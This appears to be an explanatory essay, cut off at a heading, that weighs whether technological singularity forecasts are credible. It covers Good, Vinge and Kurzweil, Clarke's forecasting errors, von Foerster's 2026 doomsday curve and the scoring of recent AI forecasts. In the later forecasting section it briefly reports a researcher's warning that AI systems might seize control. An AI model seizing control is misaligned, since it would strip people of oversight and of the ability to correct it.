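# Are predictions of a technological singularity credible forecasts or failures of imagination?

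## What singularity predictions claim and how they could be wrong

A technological singularity is a predicted period of change, driven by machines smarter than people, that is too fast or too strange for past experience to be a useful guide. Mathematicians were discussing something like it by the 1950s, a statistician worked out a mechanism in the 1960s, and a science-fiction writer made the word famous in later decades. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were using it in interviews. Some people treat the prediction as a serious forecast based on trends and arguments, while others think it is a fantasy about technology that ignores how people live. This dispute is hard to settle partly because the word covers several predictions, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

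### Where the idea came from

The oldest version of the singularity prediction appears in *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memorial article by Ulam. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a fellow mathematician, about the acceleration of technology and of changes in human life. This acceleration, he wrote, gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. That sentence is the only record of the prediction, and it mentions no thinking machines, no date and no cause except acceleration. Ulam placed it directly after von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science altogether, so the conversation may have been as much about human values as about engineering.

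The statistician Irving John Good supplied a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Vinge (1993) quoted this passage in *The Singularity*, including Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

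Most of this argument is true by definition. A machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at designing machines. The weak point is the step from "better" to "explosion". A successor might be twice as good or a hundredth of a percent better, and it might take a week or ten years to build. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the machines can improve forever while their total improvement stays below twice the first gain. Good's argument doesn't rule this out, so "unquestionably" is too strong. He was more careful in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). There he expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks like a good guess now, and declined to guess what principles the later, machine-designed machines would follow.

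Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described the explosion as a singularity. In 1983 he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts. His 1993 essay listed four ways such intelligence could arrive: a computer could become superhumanly intelligent, a large network and its users could "wake up" together, people could become so closely linked to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the brain itself. Most of these depended on better hardware, and hardware had been improving steadily for decades, so Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the "human era" shortly after.

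Vinge also expected change to be fast. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, because they have to try things out in the world, but people can run "what if" experiments in their heads thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran those experiments faster still would leave people roughly as far behind as animals are now. He noted that von Neumann seemed to be talking about ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

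In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence within a quarter of a century, far surpass it, and then merge closely with human bodies and brains. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he still describes AI as "a way of us expanding who we are". The philosopher Susan Schneider objects in the same article that after enough changes, the person who remains may not be you. Vinge also thought a merger was possible, and even easier to achieve than pure AI, but it gave him little comfort. Both men use the word "singularity", but Vinge forecasts the end of the human era while Kurzweil forecasts a great expansion of what humans are.

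Writers also use "singularity" both for growth that reaches infinity and for growth that stays finite. In mathematics, a quantity can reach infinity at a finite date, and *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) similarly defines the technological singularity as infinite progress in finite time. But *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which never reaches infinity on any date. Kurzweil is one of them. In the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil Library), growth rates stay finite but look vertical to people who have not enhanced themselves. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which machine intelligence goes to infinity in finite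 time. Refuting the strong version, for example by pointing out that computers need energy, does not refute the weak one.

### Three claims in one

A more useful division for testing the idea comes from the philosopher Dan Williams. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the current view into three claims:

- **Self-improvement.** Within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, and this will greatly speed up AI progress.
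- **Superintelligence.** The process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
- **Transformation.** The world will then change radically within a very short time, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade, where electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

Each claim predicts both the direction of change and its speed. Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics, but he thinks their best arguments challenge only the speed and scale of the change, not its direction. They give reasons to expect slower self-improvement, patchier superintelligence and a more gradual transformation.

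A person can consistently accept that AI will improve itself and reject the claim that it will transform the world. AI research happens mostly on computers, where a system can write code, run an experiment and read the result without waiting for anyone. Much of the rest of life involves waiting for other people or for physical processes. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) mentions rentosertib, a lung-disease drug that Insilico Medicine created with generative AI. Its trial is to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks. Even a system that designed the molecule in an afternoon would still have to wait for the trial results, and then for regulators to review the drug, factories to make it and doctors to change their habits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, concedes in the same report that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments are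 slow and data are limited.

Defenders of the transformation claim can answer with Vinge's point about running experiments in the head. If a machine could simulate the patients well enough, nobody would need the 52 weeks. They can also answer that machines could do the physical work. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) imagines robots running the whole supply chain for making more robots, chip factories and data centres. So the disagreement is about how many of the delays in ordinary life come from a shortage of intelligence. More intelligence may help less where a delay comes from a shortage of data about human bodies, or from people who want to argue about a law before they pass it.

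Altman is also a good example of a believer who weakens the last claim. In his essay, he accepts an early form of self-improvement, thinks superintelligence is close, and suggests that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a month. Yet he writes that in "the most important ways" the 2030s may not be wildly different, because people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He also expects people to find new work and new things to want, and wonders to become routine. A critic of the singularity could agree with much of this, although a few lines later Altman says that in other important ways the decade will be wildly different from any before it.

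Vinge agreed with the sceptics on one point. He thought that technological progress without superhuman minds would produce a glut of riches that people never properly absorbed, and he saw slow absorption as the normal case. His prediction of radical change therefore depends heavily on superintelligence arriving. If it does not, the problem of slow adaptation remains.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

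Both sides in this argument like to say that the other can't face the future, and the science writer and novelist Arthur C. Clarke supplied the terms for that accusation. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), he sorted bad technological predictions into two kinds. His chapter on the first, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), covers failures of nerve, in which a forecaster has all the relevant facts but won't accept where they lead. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry a person on long flights through the air, at about the time the Wright brothers were fitting a petrol engine to their aircraft. Newcomb had enough imagination to allow that some new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might change matters, but he missed that the means of flight already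 existed.

The next chapter, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), describes a more forgivable error, the failure of imagination. The forecaster handles the known facts correctly, but vital facts are still undiscovered and he does not admit that they might exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemical make-up of the stars. Astronomers later determined it by analyzing starlight with a spectroscope. The physicist Ernest Rutherford mocked the idea of harnessing atomic energy because he had not allowed for a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. Others achieved such a reaction five years after his death.

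All of these people said that something would not happen. Clarke thought too much imagination was much rarer than too little, so critics who call the singularity a failure of imagination are using his phrase more loosely. In their view, the missing fact is the ordinary behaviour of people rather than an undiscovered law of physics. People put new machines to uses their inventors did not plan, refuse some of them, and get bored with others. The criticism is fair when a forecast describes the machines of 2040 in detail but assumes that people will not have changed.

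Believers reply by accusing skeptics of a failure of nerve. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) complained that our forebears expected the future to be pretty much like their present. Clarke advised following technical extrapolations to their logical conclusion, and AI now offers a trend to extrapolate. Williams cites measurements of the length of software tasks that leading AI systems complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024.

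How well this charge holds up depends on what counts as having all the relevant facts. Rocket engineers could calculate from published equations how much fuel would lift a given load, and the people who scoffed had not read those equations. A trend in software tasks is weaker evidence, because it records what has happened and no known law implies that it will continue. Still, someone who says AI will not manage longer software tasks next year is in a position fairly similar to Newcomb's. The comparison does not extend to someone who doubts that family life will be unrecognisable in ten years, because no equation leads from longer software tasks to that outcome.

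Clarke collected examples of sceptics who turned out to be wrong, so his list can't show how often sceptics are right. One example is the astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. The real figure was about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed a wasteful path and too low an acceleration. Clarke concluded that no equation can give the right answer from wrong assumptions, which applies equally to equations used to predict a runaway.

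Charles Babbage worked out the principles of automatic computing in the early nineteenth century but could not build his engine because nobody could yet make parts precise enough. Clarke refused to call this a failure of imagination and said Babbage was born a hundred years too soon. In Williams's terms, Babbage was right about direction but badly wrong about speed. Singularity predictions may be most likely to go wrong in the same way.

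### What would make such a forecast credible

Observational Epidemiology's *Arthur C Clarke and the futurist's inflection point* (2018) quotes a passage from about 1964 in which Clarke warned that predictions that sound reasonable soon look ridiculously conservative. If he was right, sounding absurd doesn't rule a prediction out. But plenty of predictions that sound absurd really are absurd, so readers need a better test than how a prediction sounds.

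A forecast should give a date, or at least a range. Vinge gave a range after a colleague pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the previous thirty years. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought it more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century, which ended without it.

The forecast also needs an outcome that people can check, and the word "singularity" is too vague for that. Altman wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon", meaning the point of no return around a black hole. In July 2026 he said "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). By December, Sanders reports, he was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". If one of the best-informed people in the industry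 can place the same event in the past, the present and the future within eighteen months, no observation will settle whether it has happened. Narrower wording helps a little. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI system Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since the nineteenth century. That is superhuman by one standard, but it doesn't meet Good's, which requires a machine that surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities.

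A stated mechanism gives people something to look for before the predicted date. Vinge provided this unusually well. He even said that if he was wrong, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further progress. Vinge also acknowledged the uncertainty about how much computing power the brain has. At a 1992 workshop, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. With its main input this uncertain, the mechanism can support a guess about the direction of progress but not much confidence about a particular year.

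Finally, a forecast is more credible if the forecaster has been right before on similar questions. Ulam said that von Neumann's forecasts of the politics leading to the Second World War, and of events during it, were mostly "amazingly correct". But after the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, and it did not. Williams notes that superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Nobody has a record of forecasting singularities, so everyone has to rely on a record from some other set of past cases, and people disagree about which set to use.

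Vinge described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future", and defined the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded". *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) treats this discontinuity as one of three features that all careful accounts share, along with acceleration and superintelligence. A forecaster who says that nobody can see past a certain point can't also offer a checkable picture of what follows. A sceptic who promises that people will adapt as they always have also has a problem, because under Vinge's definition past experience would no longer be a guide. The definition can't settle the dispute for either side, and it doesn't show that such an event will occur.

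People can check Vinge's predictions about the lead-up to a singularity. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. Both could happen without a singularity, so seeing them would support his forecast only modestly, but their absence would be much stronger evidence against it.

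## How past predictions have turned out

### The doomsday of November 2026

One prediction of a mathematical singularity fell due on Friday 13 November 2026. It concerned the number of people on Earth. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for a curve that passed close to all of them. The best fit was

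N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people alive and t is the year. It typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent, which is impressive for one short formula covering a hundred generations.

Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left halves. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the doubling time would fall from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. In mid-November 2026 the denominator reaches zero and the predicted population becomes infinite.

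Curves like this reach infinity because the growth rate rises as the total gets bigger. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up. The forecast assumed that people would multiply faster as their numbers grew, because they can talk to each other and a larger population would cooperate better against natural hazards.

Nobody should have taken the exact day seriously, because the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the date was a joke. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster meant it as a tongue-in-cheek warning that people should curb population growth before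 the planet's limits did.

The formula was serious work, though. *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* calculates that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his own day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. A forecast that gets closer like this as data come in looks trustworthy. The formula then did well for three decades on population figures collected after it was published. Umpleby's 1987 check, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, found population ahead of the forecast. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the predicted doomsday.

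After that the formula failed quickly. It gives about 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion, and 10.9 billion for 2010, when there were about 7 billion. The population is now around 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), and demographers in dozens of countries worry about falling birth rates instead.

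The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, but growth stayed fast enough to keep the population above the predicted curve for a while. The formula therefore kept fitting for about a quarter of a century after the growth pattern behind it had begun to change, and a check of the population totals alone in 1985 would have found nothing wrong.

Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, whose last page says that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family. Von Foerster and his coauthors thought this would be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned heavy taxes on large families as one proposal. The global birth rate has since fallen by roughly half.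 Some governments pushed for this, China's hardest of all, but birth rates also fell in countries where the government applied no pressure. The paper was about right on the size of the change, but its authors did not expect families to make most of it on their own.

This population forecast is close to an ideal example for people who call singularity predictions a failure of imagination. The data were good and the mechanism was plausible, but the forecast failed because people came to want fewer children. The example fits so well partly because population growth depends on billions of private decisions about children, whereas growth in the power of AI systems depends on the decisions of far fewer people.

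### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The people who predicted superhuman machines had far less than two thousand years of data to work from. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, and none was built. He understood the argument for an intelligence explosion as well as anyone at the time, but that did not help him predict when one would happen.

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 still has four years to run. His talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) expands on his account of how he might be wrong. It supposes that people never work out how to write the necessary software. Projects meant to exploit powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until "no amount of money can disguise the failure". Customers stop buying faster computers because nobody can make proper use of them. Manufacturers then slow down, and chips stop improving even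 though physics would allow further progress. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams, and imagined that by 2040 elderly nerds would be wandering around their retirement homes asking where the Singularity was.

One of Vinge's symptoms of a failed singularity was that writing software would remain a job for software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs largely on their own, had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Demand for hardware has not collapsed either. Sceptical economists now worry that companies have built more data centres than their customers will pay for. The failure Vinge described has therefore not happened, although a singularity could fail to arrive for plenty of other reasons.

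Vinge said in the same talk that he still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. In his happiest alternative, which oddly recalls von Foerster, population declines peacefully and everyone reaches a high standard of living. Vinge thought that what he called the plasticity of the human psyche would help, and that it could show itself within a single generation, so he evidently didn't assume that people would stay the same while machines changed.

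Kurzweil's best-known dates are 2029, for machines that match human intelligence, and 2045, for the singularity. Neither date has arrived, but he has made many smaller predictions with earlier dates. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to judge the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, and they marked fewer than half as true. When Armstrong later repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019, volunteers marked more than half as plainly false.

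The two sets of graders used different lists, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Much of a grader's verdict depends on whether they count a technology as having arrived when it works or when people use it. Kurzweil expected that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition worked by then, but people kept typing, so a generous grader could mark the prediction correct and a strict one could mark it wrong.

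Kurzweil has also been generous in estimating his own biological age. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he claimed that a huge daily intake of pills had kept it at about 40 for fifteen years. The economist John Quiggin, who reviewed the book in 2005 and reprinted the review two decades later in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026), observed that the dust jacket photograph showed a man in his early fifties.

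### The sceptics' forecasts

People who expected slow progress also made forecasts that can now be checked. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would earn a gold-medal score by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. An AI system did so in July 2025. AI specialists had given 8.6 percent, which was better but still a poor forecast.

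One surprise proves little, because events with a 2.3 percent chance do happen about once in 43 tries. It matters more if the misses all lean the same way. The writer Benjamin Todd checked eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, that AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule for company leaders is that if they say six months, expect six to eighteen. Some of his comparisons:

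| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
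| Share of work tasks done with AI help, by end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No (most forecasters) | No |

Todd expected more progress than most on the first two questions, but his forecasts were still far off. He gives two reasons. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. Moving from 2 to 4 percent on a hard test takes about as much progress as moving from 10 to 20 percent, so a forecaster who sees a score rise by two points and predicts another two-point rise will guess much too low.

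The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Williams notes that AI produced a computer-checked proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt did predict the advance in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

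Even forecasters who knew about this bias had trouble correcting for it. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 50% reliability by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but Cotra suspected that the trend had steepened and guessed 24. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative because a new model had raised the measured length from about five hours to about twelve. The plausible range for the new measurement was 5 to 66 hours, so some of the jump may have been noise.

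A smaller scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), seems to show the opposite. It tracks twelve of the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Five had come due by August 2026, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

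Five forecasts are too few to support a percentage, and choosing the loudest ones overrepresents people who exaggerate. Both lists can be right. Todd mostly scored large groups' median forecasts of test results and revenue, which were too cautious. Two of the Ledger's four misses were predictions about jobs, whose outcome depended on whether hospitals and offices changed how they worked.

### Kokotajlo's scenarios

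In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described, year by year, how AI might develop up to 2026. Such a scenario is harder to write than a list of separate numbers because its parts have to fit together. Williams says it has held up surprisingly well, and counts it as evidence that the people with the most dramatic views on AI have often forecast better than their critics. Writing before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo expected chatbots to become a mass product and companies to spend ever more on training. His political predictions were less accurate. He imagined AI-powered propaganda and censorship dividing the internet into separate territories for rival ideologies, but it has not divided that neatly.

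Kokotajlo then led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and the company has superintelligence by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both co-wrote the scenario, compared how fast each quantity had moved in 2025 with what they had predicted and put the overall pace at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July 2026, newer data had raised that figure to about 75 percent.

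The average combines errors in both directions. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent on a standard test of software repairs by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. It also predicted that the leading company would have revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The revenue gap then widened. Todd notes that the scenario predicted $38 billion for the largest company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

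If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Either way, they would be off by one to three years, far less than Good. But they were grading their own predictions, and the result depends on the choice of average. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent for the same period. The predictions they could grade were also the ordinary ones, and the prediction of superintelligence can't be graded yet.

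The writer Ramez Naam thinks tests of this kind measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he looked at data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks their AI systems can complete 80 percent of the time. The task lengths in *AI 2027* were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

An error of that size may not be fatal to the scenario. If task lengths double every four months, a factor of 111 is just under seven doublings, so *AI 2027* would have predicted events a little more than two years too early. This assumes that the real-world figure is growing as fast as the test results, but Naam says it is growing much more slowly at OpenAI. If so, the delay is longer than two years and getting longer.

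### Postponed, or next year

By autumn 2026, well-informed people could look at this record and disagree by decades about what would come next. Quiggin's October article was subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", a reference to the old joke that fusion power is always 20 years away.

Part of Quiggin's argument is that fast progress can be narrow. In 2005 he waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to arrive from America by ship, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited, though he could have downloaded shelves of books in minutes. Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier. He thought nothing from recent biotechnology came close to penicillin or the contraceptive pill. He argued that people who work with computers all day assume everything moves as fast as their own field.

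Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, says that a great deal depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which is how strongly customers respond when the price falls. If the price halves and customers buy twice as much, they spend the same as before, and the elasticity is 1. Their spending falls if they buy less than that and rises if they buy more. After twenty halvings, computing would be a trivial expense, have the same share of the economy as before, or have begun to take over the economy. For decades the elasticity has stayed so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy has hardly moved, despite an enormous fall in the cost of computing.

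The revenue figures count against Quiggin for now. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone predicted, even as the price of a given amount of AI work has fallen. That is consistent with an elasticity above 1, though better products and first-time customers would produce the same pattern for a while. Quiggin points to signs that spending has recently flattened. He finds it "a bit more plausible" that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged, but he says nobody can tell for sure.

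His argument is therefore compatible with nearly everything in Todd's table. It allows for AI that is good at mathematics and programming, but requires that the rest of the economy have only a limited use for more of either. This is an objection to the transformation claim. As for superintelligence itself, the prediction that it is another twenty years away has little support except the history of similar predictions.

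In November several prominent forecasters instead moved their predictions much earlier. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows development. This is a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

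The forecasters acknowledged that the news had badly surprised them. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report. They changed both their view of the world and their trust in the model. They spent part of the article trying to work out why the model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

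The same group had already changed its dates several times within a year. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had moved his dates later. It quoted the risk expert Malcolm Murray, who said that many people had pushed their forecasts back as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. By April Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but readers should treat a date that moves this much in a year as a rough guess.

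Others followed in November. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had called himself "moderately bearish" about the short term the previous December, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might seize control within six to twelve months. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) stresses that Christiano considers the timing highly uncertain, but takes the warning as a further reason to shorten his own timeline.

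These people were largely reacting to the same report, so their views are not fully independent evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of it. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. He worries that some people are overreacting and asks why they needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months.

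### What forecasters have been asked

Nearly every question scored so far is about what AI can do or how much money it makes. These questions are easier to score because tests and company accounts produce numbers on known dates, while nobody regularly publishes a measure of how recognisable life is.

The last row of Todd's table comes closest. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This gives some support to the view that societies absorb technology slowly, but the question was easy, because economies have looked much the same after eighteen months in almost every period on record. A harder test would be to forecast what happens to growth, work and family life if AI progress stays fast, and check the forecasts after ten years.

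The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the panel's early results, the median expert expected AI's effect on society by 2040 to be comparable to that of electricity or the car. That would be a very large change, but it has precedents, so it would be less than a singularity in Vinge's sense. The median expert also expected 15 percent of adults to be using AI for companionship or emotional support every day by 2030, up from about 6 percent. Very few other forecasts about how people will live give a number and a date.

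Surveys of experts can produce inconsistent forecasts about work. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers may have been thinking of jobs where people would prefer a human, such as nursing, although the question was only about what would be feasible. Or they may have had no settled view, and the wording shaped their answers. Either way, it would be unwise to rely heavily on AI researchers' forecasts of the pace of change outside their own field.

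Evidence about capabilities and evidence about daily life can differ widely even for one person. In a passage quoted by Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that the singularity has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again, but he still unloads the dishwasher. He asks whether the news of September 2026, sent back twenty years, would have looked to him like the beginning of a singularity, and he answers yes. That seems fair for capabilities, since researchers surveyed less than two years earlier had expected some of those developments in the 2050s. The same test applied to his household chores would give a different answer.

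Von Foerster's curve suggests that forecasters could ask people what they want. In 1960 the population totals showed no sign of the coming slowdown in growth, but researchers could ask couples how many children they wanted, and a few were already doing so. The equivalent now would be to ask people every year whether they want a machine as their doctor, their children's teacher or their friend, and see whether the answers change.

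## How people adapted to earlier technologies, from the Luddites onward

Asking people what they want is a limited forecasting method, because nobody can say how much they will want something that hasn't been invented yet. Annalee Newitz based an objection to the singularity on this limit in an October 2010 essay for io9, *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*. Newitz described meeting a believer who said that eating potato chips after the singularity would bring sublime ecstasy, because people would be able to concentrate completely on the chip. Newitz called this prediction, which only intensified an existing pleasure, "a complete failure to imagine how technology might change society".

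Newitz used penicillin and the factory as examples of how powerful technologies work out in practice. Penicillin cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, but its massive use bred bacteria that it couldn't kill. Pamphlets promised that industrial machinery would bring a new age of leisure, but when Friedrich Engels walked through Manchester in the mid-nineteenth century, he found lives wrecked by pollution and by a city built around its factories. Newitz thinks Engels's book would have stunned the reformers of fifty years earlier, many of whom had expected industry to free the poor from physical labour.

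The penicillin example is weaker than the Manchester one. Antibiotics still save enormous numbers of people, so Newitz was wrong to write that penicillin eventually left us "just as vulnerable to disease". Alexander Fleming, who discovered the drug, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture. Doctors knew about the risk and overprescribed anyway, which is closer to what Clarke called a failure of nerve than to a failure of imagination. Most of the evidence below comes from the same decades and the same part of England as the Manchester example.

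People who cite history against the singularity often conflate two claims. The first is that ordinary life absorbs new technology, as when a family gets a telephone and carries on much as before. The second is that technology brings problems and wants that nobody foresaw. Newitz argued for the second, which is hard to reconcile with the first. Newitz wrote that it is only a slight exaggeration to say we no longer live on the same planet as people did in 1750, and that "the things our ancestors wanted are not the same things we want". If this account of radical change is right, the potato-chip enthusiast is wrong about the future, but so is a sceptic who promises that 2050 will feel much like today. Vinge, who thought our old models would stop working, could have agreed with most of Newitz's account.

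A sympathetic reply on Boing Boing made a similar point about singularity fiction, including one of Vinge's novels, which it described as full of problems lurking inside solutions. It did accept that forecasters often assume a technology will advance far enough to benefit them and then stop. Record companies correctly expected that cheap disc players would get people to buy all their music again on CD. They didn't see that the technology would keep improving until customers could copy the discs and share the music over the internet.

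### Nordmann's objection to curves

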